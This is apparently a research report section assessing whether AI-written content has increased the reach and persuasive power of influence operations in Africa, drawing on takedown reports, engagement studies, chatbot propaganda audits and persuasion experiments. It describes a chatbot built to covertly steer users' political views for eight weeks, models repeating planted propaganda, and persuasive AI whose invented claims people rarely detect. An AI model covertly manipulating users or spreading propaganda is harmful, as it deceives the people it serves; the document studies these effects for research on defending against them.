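Fish Food produced something close to a natural experiment. Its main user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the difference was more likely due to follower counts than to the use of AI.

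The figures support that conclusion. The larger account had roughly 725 times as many followers, and its tweet got roughly 2,600 times as many views. If views rose in proportion to followers, the larger account's tweet would have got about 41,000 views instead of over 150,000. The difference in followers therefore explains most of the gap, but the tweet still got between three and four times as many views as that difference would predict. Reposts, timing or better wording could all have contributed, and the smaller account may have had many inactive followers.

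An operator would need about 2,600 small accounts, each getting 57 views, to match that tweet's reach. ChatGPT could write 2,600 tweets in an afternoon, but the operator would still have to create or buy the accounts and keep X from removing them.

One batch can't show whether AI increases reach, mainly because AI wrote all six tweets. The comparison suggests that something other than AI made them perform differently, but it doesn't show how a tweet written by a person would have done on the same accounts. Whoever distributed the tweets also didn't assign them to accounts at random, so the best one may have gone to the biggest account.

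OpenAI published view counts only for the two extremes. The other four counts would show whether views rose steadily with followers or whether one tweet spread widely by chance. The follower counts date from 26 January 2026, not from the day of posting, and a tweet with 150,000 views can attract followers. X's figures count views, not people, and do not show how many views came from Africa.

### Reach before and after

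Facebook's removals between 2019 and 2022 give a rough baseline for campaigns without chatbots. The three networks it tied to Prigozhin in October 2019 had about 1.1 million followers combined, though some accounts may have followed more than one. The Tunisian firm UReputation had 3.8 million in 2020, and the network linked to people associated with Ethiopia's security agency had 1.1 million in 2021. No Bell, with 3,000 followers, and Stop News's TikTok channel, with 1,900, were far smaller.

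The decline in follower counts is not enough to conclude that AI made campaigns worse at finding followers. Facebook often removed pages that had been collecting followers for a year or more, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can ban a user who is still setting up. The figures for No Bell cover only four of the 29 pages that Meta removed, and the hired firms of 2019 and 2020 may have bought some of their followers. The decline may also have begun before AI had much effect on these campaigns. The Chinese and Togolese networks that Meta removed in 2023 had 15,500 and 65,500 followers, and Meta did not connect either to a chatbot.

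Engagement per item is weak evidence in the other direction. In 2019 the smaller of the two main Russian news pages on Facebook for the Central African Republic averaged about 33 reactions, comments and shares per post. Stop News averaged 105 likes per TikTok video, and its YouTube videos got thousands of views each. But TikTok and YouTube show clips to people who don't follow the account, which Facebook did much less in 2019, so an operator who moved from Facebook to TikTok might have seen the same rise with human-made videos.

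AI has probably not increased radio audiences. People in Bangui hear Radio Lengo Songo because it is one of the stations they can receive, and nobody has published listening figures from before or after the station began using Claude. Unless the new scripts drew listeners from other stations, the operators reached the same audience with less work.

AI's effect on planted articles is harder to judge. Some of the invented reporters that Graphika traced were already being published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Politology was placing over 500 items a month by August 2024, while only 53 articles appeared under Manuel Godsin's name. The published figures cover only scattered months and names, so they can't be compared from year to year to see whether AI has increased the number of placements.

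AI videos praising Captain Traoré reached millions of people, the largest known audience for AI content in Africa. If AI increased reach anywhere on the continent, it probably did so with these videos, though no government is known to have commissioned them.

### Do AI posts get more attention than other posts?

Several teams have compared large numbers of AI-made and other posts, though none of these studies concerns African users in particular.

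*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) covers 82,076 posts that X users flagged as misleading through Community Notes, the platform's crowdsourced fact-checking system. About 7% contained AI-made material. Those posts got 40% more impressions (the number of times X showed them) than the others. The gap shrank to 12% after adjustment for topic, tone, media type, follower count and other differences. The AI posts also got 16% more reposts and 19% more likes after the same adjustment.

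These adjusted figures may understate how much AI helps an operator's posts spread. Posts with a picture got 30% more reposts than posts without one, and those with a video got 46% more, whoever made them. AI lets someone who could otherwise only write a message add a picture or video. The adjusted 16% excludes that advantage because it controls for the type of media in each post.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) studied about 150,000 misleading posts with images or videos, also from Community Notes. It counted a post as viral if it was in the top 1% for likes, reposts and replies that month. On average, AI's share of the viral images was 1.56 times its share of all the images in the sample, and for videos the ratio was 1.25. The extra attention came mainly from likes, while real footage with a false caption drew more reposts and replies. Such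 footage was also much more common, making up 76% of the misleading videos, compared with 13% for AI.

Both samples leave out the fakes that nobody noticed, which matter most for this question. A post gets into Community Notes only if somebody notices it and objects, so most of LKM's articles and the Kenyan marketer's batches of 50 would never have qualified. The two studies show that AI-made fakes did somewhat better than others among the fakes people noticed, but not how many AI-made fakes went unnoticed.

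Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, controlled for differences between accounts by comparing each author's posts with one another. They scored nearly a million public posts on LinkedIn, a professional networking site, using software that estimates how much AI contributed to a text, from 0 to 1. Each 0.1 increase in the score was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments, or about 16% more over the whole range.

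Ten features that a human writer could copy explained 92% of the association between AI assistance and higher engagement. For example, longer posts did better and posts with links did worse, and AI-assisted posts were longer and had fewer links. Authors who increased their use of AI over time got 5.6% more engagement per post and posted 10.7% more often, for about 17% more total engagement. They may also have been trying harder in general, which would raise both figures even without AI.

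*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) found the opposite on the blogging site Medium, where articles that a detector classified as AI-written got fewer likes and comments than those it classified as human-written, whether their writers had small or large followings. The models of 2024 wrote worse than today's, and Medium's readers may care more about style than LinkedIn's do.

Even the favourable studies find adjusted gains of only 10% to 20% per post, which is trivial beside the 725-fold difference in followers between the two Fish Food accounts. None of the four studies examined WhatsApp, radio, or posts from a state-backed operation. Wu and colleagues also left out posts under 50 words, which would exclude nearly everything the Kenyan marketer wrote.

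### Readers who leave no trace

The reach of AI content may have grown without showing up in takedown reports, which mostly count followers, likes and views on social media. Those figures leave out people who find a planted article through a search engine or get its claim from a chatbot.

LKM's software required each article to contain three or four links to other pages on the same site, to raise the sites in search rankings. Anthropic could see that few people reacted to the articles, but only the sites' owners and the search companies would know how many people had clicked on them.

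Search results also carry propaganda that a list of suspect websites would not catch. *SWARM* (2026) is a multilingual dataset of search results that people labelled by whether they supported Russian propaganda narratives. Judging the results by their source missed most of those that did, many of which came from mainstream outlets. Such a list would also miss a columnist like Godsin, since a reader who searches for Rheinmetall's South African subsidiary may find the accusation on an established newspaper's website.

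Editors do not always look closely at what they publish. OpenAI found one of No Bell's articles on a Ghanaian news website with the dashes removed, apparently to hide that a model had written it. This left a garbled sentence at the top, which a careful editor would presumably have fixed. Other journalists can then quote such an article, and their readers see a real reporter's name. Journalists do quote invented people, as Graphika found with nine fake experts, but nobody has counted the readers of those stories.

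### What chatbots repeat

A chatbot can pick up propaganda from its training data or from planted pages it finds when searching the web. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network seems to be aiming for both. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) puts the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone, and Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* reports that some of its sites are about Burkina Faso and Niger.

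Tests of how often chatbots repeat Russian false narratives have produced very different results. In a NewsGuard audit covered by Militarnyi, chatbots repeated them in 33% of cases. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the British think-tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models in 2026. It tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a front organisation that Prigozhin founded. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them.

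*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes the largest and most reassuring test. The study's system wrote 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and news coverage of Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions drawn from propaganda agreed with its narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When models presented the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. They sometimes cited Pravda sites, but cited reliable news sources far more often.

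Greene and Shapiro think earlier audits exaggerated the problem mainly because they asked too few questions, which is probably a large part of the explanation. The choice of questions matters too. An obscure claim from a front organisation may appear on few pages besides the front's own, so a chatbot that searches for it has little else to use.

The result for Ukraine may not carry over to Africa. Thousands of journalists have covered the war in Ukraine, and a chatbot can find their work in seconds. A question about a mining contract in Bangui might turn up only a few articles, some of them from outlets that Politology pays. Chatbots could therefore reject Russian claims about Ukraine and still repeat a planted story about a Central African politician. There seems to be no published test of this.

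No chatbot test seems to have used an African language either. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in seven languages, and the Social Science Research Council reproduces the results. The share of answers that contained a false claim or gave no answer was highest in Russian (55%) and Chinese (51%) and lowest in French (34%). In English it was 43%. French was also one of the two languages with the lowest rates in a test by ISD, a think-tank that counted how often four chatbots cited Russian state sources on Ukraine. Nine of the 60 French answers cited them. These results are mildly encouraging for French-speaking Africa, but chatbots may do worse on Niger, which French newspapers have covered far less thoroughly than Ukraine.

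Quelle and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* which found that models rate governments more favourably when asked in the national language of a country with tighter media control. This is probably because state media make up more of the available text in that language. If this holds for Amharic or Kinyarwanda, the Ethiopian and Rwandan governments could be reaching chatbot users through their ordinary state media, without a covert operation.

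The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found most chatbots gave users content from RT and Sputnik, which the EU has banned. The ban does not apply in Dakar or Nairobi, so chatbots there can also quote Russian state media legally.

Chatbots are therefore a plausible route for hidden growth in reach, but the best evidence suggests that leading models resist propaganda on a well-covered subject. How many people in Africa they expose to it depends on how many ask them about politics and how often the answers are wrong, and none of these tests measures how many people ask. Researchers could at least estimate how often the answers are wrong with a modest test. They could turn the claims in Godsin's 53 articles into neutral questions, put them to the main chatbots in English, French, Swahili, Hausa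 and Amharic, and count how often the answers repeat the claim or cite one of the articles.

### A comparison that would settle it

Wu and colleagues' method would suit influence operations well, because comparing posts from the same account removes the effect of follower counts. According to OpenAI, the accounts that posted Fish Food's text also seem to have posted things its models did not write. OpenAI knows which posts came from ChatGPT, and X knows how many times it showed each post and in which countries. If the two companies matched their records, researchers could compare the views of AI and other posts from one account in the same week. Some of the other posts might have come from another company's model, which would make the difference in views look smaller than it is.

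That would show whether an AI post does better than a human one, but AI's main advantage may be that operators can post more. Reach is better measured by the number of different people in the target country who saw anything from the operation in a month. Platforms could count this for operations that switched to AI and for similar ones that hadn't yet, over the same months, so that any change in the platform's algorithm would affect both groups. If an operation doubles its output and reaches the same 20,000 people twice as often, that result would fit the distribution view. If it reaches 40,000 people while the others' reach stays the same, AI has increased reach.

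Measuring reach among radio listeners and newspaper readers would require a survey. Interviewers could ask a random sample of adults whether they had heard a story that only the operation had spread. They would also ask about an unpublished story the researchers had invented, since some people say they have heard stories they haven't. If 30% recognised the operation's story and 8% the invented one, the operation would have reached somewhere over 20% of adults. Researchers rarely know in advance when a station will start using AI, so they would have to repeat the survey every few months in several countries and wait for a leak or a takedown report to reveal when the station made the change.

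## Whether AI content persuades more

Because people who hear an operation's story may forget it, reject it or have already believed it, researchers have to measure persuasion by comparing people who received a message with similar people who didn't. Few have done this with African audiences, and the main experiments on AI persuasion took place in Britain and the United States.

### Chinese and Russian messages without AI

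The best evidence from African respondents concerns Chinese state media. In a 2022 study reported in *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), Daniel Mattingly and five co-authors showed people in 19 countries real messages from the Chinese and American governments' foreign media. An article in *The Diplomat* by a member of the team lists Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa among the countries. The Chinese messages strengthened people's belief that the Communist Party delivers growth, stability and competent leadership. They also moved the average respondent from slightly preferring the American political model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. The American messages did less well when the two competed.

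Domino Theory's *Chinese messaging more effective than America's* reports a sample of 6,276 people, or about 330 per country. According to CSIS's *Chinese state media abroad more effective than expected*, the researchers divided them into four groups, which leaves roughly 80 Kenyans per group. The margin of error for Kenya alone would therefore be about 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread), which is larger than many effects in this field. The average over 19 countries is much more precise than any estimate for Kenyans or Nigerians alone.

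The researchers gave people in the experiment the material to look at, whereas China normally has to attract an audience. USIP (2023), an American institute that studies conflict, reports that China spends untold millions of dollars a year on propaganda aimed at Africa and that its favourability still lags by some measures. In *Popular perceptions of Russia lag, even as its influence grows across Africa*, Ghambi, Torsu and Logan (2026) report that 64% of people surveyed by Afrobarometer in 24 countries viewed China's influence positively in 2019–2021 and 65% in 2024–2025. Chinese messages may well persuade the people who see them without changing national opinion, either because few people see them or because most already liked China.

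There seems to be no comparable experiment on Russian messages. Arbuzova, Olofsgård and Perrotta Berlin (2026), in *Russian Disinformation in Kenya*, write that no experimental evidence exists on how young Kenyans respond to them. Their plan, dated August 2026, is to recruit about 5,000 Kenyans aged 18 to 40 in Nairobi and other towns. Everyone will read two social media posts. One questions why Western companies sell genetically modified crops in Kenya, and the other imitates posts that lure Kenyans into working for the Russian military. About 4,000 of them will then get a warning from either the EU or a local fact-checker, as a post or a radio announcement. Because everyone reads both posts, the study can measure the effect of the warnings but not the effect of the posts.

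Russian claims also often reach people who already agree with them. Researchers writing in Asia Times, apparently about the four-country survey by Madrid-Morales and colleagues, report that most respondents accepted the claim about NATO's expansion and another that blamed the food and energy crises on sanctions against Russia. A campaign that repeats these claims has few people left to persuade, though it may make believers more confident or more willing to act.

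### What opinion trends can show

Across the 38 countries that Afrobarometer surveyed in 2024 and 2025, 36% of people called Russia's influence positive and 23% called it negative. In the 24 countries with earlier figures, positive views had risen by 3 percentage points in about five years and negative views by 6. If Russia's campaigns were meant to make it popular across the continent, they have had little success.

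The average combines countries where opinion moved in opposite directions. Positive views rose from 56% to 88% in Mali and fell from 63% to 49% in neighbouring Guinea. Three of the countries where Russia has been most active are missing. Niger's government did not allow a survey, insecurity limited the survey in Burkina Faso, and Afrobarometer has never worked in the Central African Republic.

Some researchers have credited Russian campaigns with the change in the Sahel. *Shifting alliances in West Africa* (Terren, Van Aelst and Van Damme, 2025), a paper for the EU's security studies institute, uses Gallup polls. Approval of Russia's leadership rose from 64% to 89% in Mali between 2019 and 2023, and from 55% to 81% in Burkina Faso, but only from 53% to 59% in Benin. Approval of France's leadership fell from around 50% to below 20% in Mali and Burkina Faso, and from 63% to 58% in Benin. The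 paper concludes that Russian information manipulation has probably contributed, partly because approval rose along with its measure of Russian "engagement". The correlation was 0.87 in Mali and 0.92 in Burkina Faso, where 1 would be a perfect match.

This correlation is weak evidence of the campaigns' effects. The engagement measure is the share of foreign news articles about a country that also mention Russia, so it rises when Wagner arrives or ministers sign an arms deal, even if no one runs a campaign. In addition, any two things that grow steadily over a few years will correlate strongly, so the number of Malians with smartphones might correlate with approval of Russia just as well.

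It is hard to tell how much influence operations improved Russia's standing in Mali between Afrobarometer's surveys of 2020 and 2024. In that period, soldiers took power, French troops left, Wagner arrived and the government took RFI and France 24 off the air. Any of these could have improved Russia's standing without fake accounts. Some people may also have become more careful about what they told interviewers. Terren and colleagues describe campaigns that tried to intimidate critics of the juntas.

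Comparing countries provides limited evidence. Russian campaigns in South Africa increased between 2021 and 2023, yet approval of Russia's leadership stayed at around 30%, which suggests that campaigns alone are not enough to raise approval. Smaller changes in opinion depend on the pollster and the question. In Benin, Gallup's figure for approval of Russia's leadership rose by 6 points, while Afrobarometer's figure for positive views of Russia's influence fell by 5 points over roughly the same years.

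Ghambi and colleagues also compared views of Russia by news source, but warned that they could not tell who had seen a Russian campaign. Among people who never get news from social media, 32% viewed Russia's influence positively and 21% negatively. Among frequent users, the figures were 38% and 26%. Following the news seems mostly to help people form an opinion, whether positive or negative. Radio listeners leaned slightly towards Russia, while newspaper readers leaned slightly against it, even though a Russian network pays newspapers. These differences are small, though, and newspaper readers differ from other people in many ways.

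A trend would be better evidence if researchers could compare similar villages just inside and just outside the range of one station, such as Radio Lengo Songo. They would need surveys from before the station opened, and Afrobarometer has none for the Central African Republic.

### Articles written by a model

Experiments avoid these problems by deciding at random who sees what. In an early experiment on AI propaganda, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) gave Americans news articles written by foreign propagandists or articles on the same claims written by GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) reports that 43.5% of people who read GPT-3's articles agreed with the claim, compared with 24.4% of a control group.

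About 19 more people in every 100 agreed with the propaganda's claim after reading one GPT-3 article, which is a large effect. Human-written propaganda also worked, and GPT-3 matched it only when a fluent English speaker improved the prompt, picked the best outputs or did both. Today's models write far better than GPT-3, so a skilled editor should matter less. Even so, in the experiment on DC Weekly, a site that switched to AI in 2023, articles were about as persuasive after the switch as before.

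Telling readers that AI wrote a text does not seem to protect them from being persuaded by it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested arguments that GPT-4o wrote for four policy proposals on which most people had no strong views. Some readers were told that AI had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and some nothing about the author. The AI label did not make the message less persuasive. This suggests that YouTube's "altered or synthetic content" notice won't do much to weaken a video praising Captain Traoré. However, the study tested reasoned arguments, which depend less on who made them than a fake endorsement from Beyoncé does.

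### Conversations with a persuasive model

AI's persuasive advantage is clearest in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a model that tried to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

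| Who did the persuading | Points gained over the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI, limited to the debaters' speed and message length | About the same as the coached debaters |
| AI without those limits | About 13 to 14 |

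The debaters could win up to £1,000 and had time to prepare, and some were world champions. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments appeared as persuasive as the unrestricted AI.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Without those limits, it answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when their partner had made things up.

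This matters for Africa because posts in most known campaigns are too short to hold 37 claims. The Kenyan marketer's comments were a sentence or two long, as are many of the replies that other operators post. A model that writes 50 words at a time may be no better than a very good human writer. It is still an improvement for an operator who would otherwise hire influencers, since even the limited AI shifted people's views about twice as much as ordinary online workers did.

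The other gain is scale. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation. A model can hold thousands of conversations at once for far less, so an operator with willing listeners could afford to use this kind of persuasion on a whole electorate, which was once too expensive.

Most of the effect did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. An operator who wants to change votes would therefore have to talk to people shortly before an election or keep talking to them.

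### One open conversation and eight weeks of hints

In those experiments, people had agreed to take part in a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people during ordinary use, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT and recruited voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups.

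For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant that quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used a normal assistant, and at the end one of them also had a single chat with a bot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero.

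The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and four in ten users never heard about it, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. When the subject did come up, the persuasive part had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the rest.

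The gap would probably narrow with time, because the researchers measured the 21-point effect straight after the conversation. If that effect faded as fast as the one in the British experiments, about 3 points would remain after several months. This is a rough guess, since it combines studies from two countries on different subjects, and the effect of the hints might fade too.

Velez and colleagues point out that a company determined to manipulate its users could go beyond changing a chatbot's instructions and train the model to persuade, or have it draw on biased sources. African operators mostly can't do this because they don't own the chatbots people use. The closest they can come is to fill the web with pages for chatbots to find, as the Pravda network apparently does. A government that promoted its own national assistant would have much more control.

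### From paid volunteers to people who scroll past

Participants in all these experiments were paid or recruited to look at the material, but the documented campaigns in Africa mostly published posts, articles and videos that people were free to ignore.

| What operators did | Nearest experiment | What differs in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Posted comments in batches, as in Kenya and Rwanda | None | People glance at each comment, and the impression of a crowd may matter more than any argument |
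| Placed articles in newspapers, as No Bell did | Goldstein and colleagues | Most readers skip the article, but those who read it may trust the newspaper |
| Broadcast AI-written stories in Bangui | None | Listeners hear the same station every day, for years |
| Circulated videos praising Traoré | None | The videos offer music and heroism instead of arguments |
| Published pages that chatbots may repeat | Velez and colleagues | The operator does not control what the chatbot says |
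| Answered real users from AI personas, as on Sudan | Hackenburg and colleagues | Strangers have not agreed to talk, and exchanges are short |

Suppose 10,000 people see a link to a planted article, 2% open it and half of those read to the end. If the article works as well as GPT-3's did, about 19 more of those 100 readers will agree with its claim when they finish. Suppose the operator instead messages 10,000 strangers and 1% stay for a proper conversation. At the 21-point rate, about 21 of them will change sides. The reading and reply rates are invented, but the example shows that doubling either one helps the operator as much as doubling the message's persuasive power.

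Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied a real campaign in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* and found that the agency's 2016 tweets had no detectable effect. They linked Americans' survey answers to their Twitter feeds and compared people who had seen more of the tweets with people who had seen fewer. Exposure was heaviest among strong Republicans, most of whom would have voted for Donald Trump anyway. The study covers one platform and posts written by people, and it could have missed a small effect. It also compared people whose feeds already differed, without assigning anyone to see the tweets.

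That leaves long conversations as the main threat, if operators can get people to have them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by some of the researchers behind the British experiments, found that long, fact-heavy conversations were the most effective. It did not establish whether people would sit through them outside a paid survey. Political parties in Ghana and Nigeria already campaign on WhatsApp, where chatting with a stranger is less unusual than in the comments under a news video. But the published African cases include no campaign that held long conversations with large numbers of voters.

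### What a campaign can do without changing minds

A campaign can succeed by getting people who already agree with it to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues add that facts, which work best for changing opinions, work less well for getting people to act, and that effects on attitudes and behaviour need not go together. In their last experiment, people could donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, a model increased donations by about 21 pence per person and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

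There is evidence from Africa that false content can mobilise people, but not that AI contributed. False stories about UN peacekeepers helped bring angry crowds onto the streets in eastern Congo in 2022. A less obvious case comes from Kenya, where Arbuzova and colleagues describe criminal syndicates that posed as recruiters for jobs abroad and directed Kenyans into Russian military service. A fake job advert only has to reach a few people who need work, even if it doesn't improve their opinion of Russia, and a model could write it in every language they speak.

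Intimidation needs an even smaller audience, as with the death threat to the Ugandan climate activist. Many Malian journalists worry about censorship or censor themselves, but nobody has measured how much of that fear comes from online abuse and how much from the government's power to arrest people or close a newspaper. AI can make abuse look as if it comes from many different people, so it probably helps intimidation more than persuasion, though this is a judgement based on how the tools work, not a finding.

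A campaign can also mislead officials about what the public wants. Before Mali suspended RFI and France 24, pro-Russian networks had called for a boycott of both. Terren and colleagues write that the calls were "seemingly heeded". The junta had its own quarrel with France, so it may not have needed the calls or believed they reflected public opinion, but apparent public demand would still have been a useful excuse.

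Terren and colleagues suggest that the EU use their engagement measure as an early warning of Russian campaigns. The measure draws on GDELT, a database that monitors tens of thousands of news sources and counts coverage without checking its accuracy. If GDELT collects some of the outlets that publish Politology's paid articles, the network could also mislead foreign officials by making Russia look more involved in a small country than it is.

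AI content can also make people distrust true information, as when President Bongo's opponents in Gabon called a real video a deepfake. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people who stop believing what they read may ignore public-health advice or refuse to take part in peacebuilding, but they do not measure this effect.

In the American field experiment, users whose assistant had been dropping hints rated it slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their stated trust in it did not fall. Users noticed something, but the difference was only about 0.12 standard deviations. In the British experiments, however, people rarely spotted false claims from a fluent conversation partner. If both results hold in Africa, people may become more suspicious in general without getting better at judging whom to doubt.

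### An experiment in Senegal

Senegal would be a good place to test whether AI makes a campaign more persuasive. In an Afrobarometer (2026) survey published in April, 45% of Senegalese called France's influence negative and 35% called it positive. The country also faces the policy question of whether to keep the CFA franc, the regional currency that France guarantees. People with a grievance against France and people without one could therefore read the same arguments about the currency.

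Researchers could recruit 8,000 adults by phone and send them a free WhatsApp news digest for eight weeks, in French or Wolof, as text or voice messages. Everyone could ignore it, as they can ignore anything else on their phones. There would be five groups of 1,600:

- The first group would get only ordinary news.
- The second would also get two opinion pieces a week by experienced Senegalese writers.
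- The third would get two a week from a model.
- The fourth would get five a week from the model, because operators mainly use AI to produce more.
- The fifth would get the same two pieces as the third, plus a chatbot that argues with anyone who replies.

Half the people in each of the last four groups would receive arguments for leaving the currency and half would receive arguments for keeping it, so that the study would not push the public in one direction. The researchers would use only accurate claims, and would tell people at the start that some items were meant to persuade and that a model might have written them. A separate team would ask people about the currency before the digest began, when it ended and six months later. It would also ask whether they had discussed the subject with anyone, and whether they believed a true news report.

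With groups of this size, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations, or about 0.07 if the first survey predicts later answers well. It would miss an effect as small as that of the eight weeks of hints, but an effect that small would not justify alarm about persuasion, as the threat view holds. Comparing people who dislike France with people who like it would be less precise, with only differences of about 0.2 or more detectable.

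If the second and third groups changed their views equally, a model would be no more persuasive than good local writers, and its advantage would be that it is cheaper. If the fourth group changed its views more than the third, quantity would matter, as the threat view holds. The fifth group would show how much a conversation changes people's views and how many people choose to have one. If the chatbot changed the minds of most people who answered it but only one in fifty answered, the distribution view would be right about ordinary campaigns, and an operator would do best to spend money on getting more people to reply.
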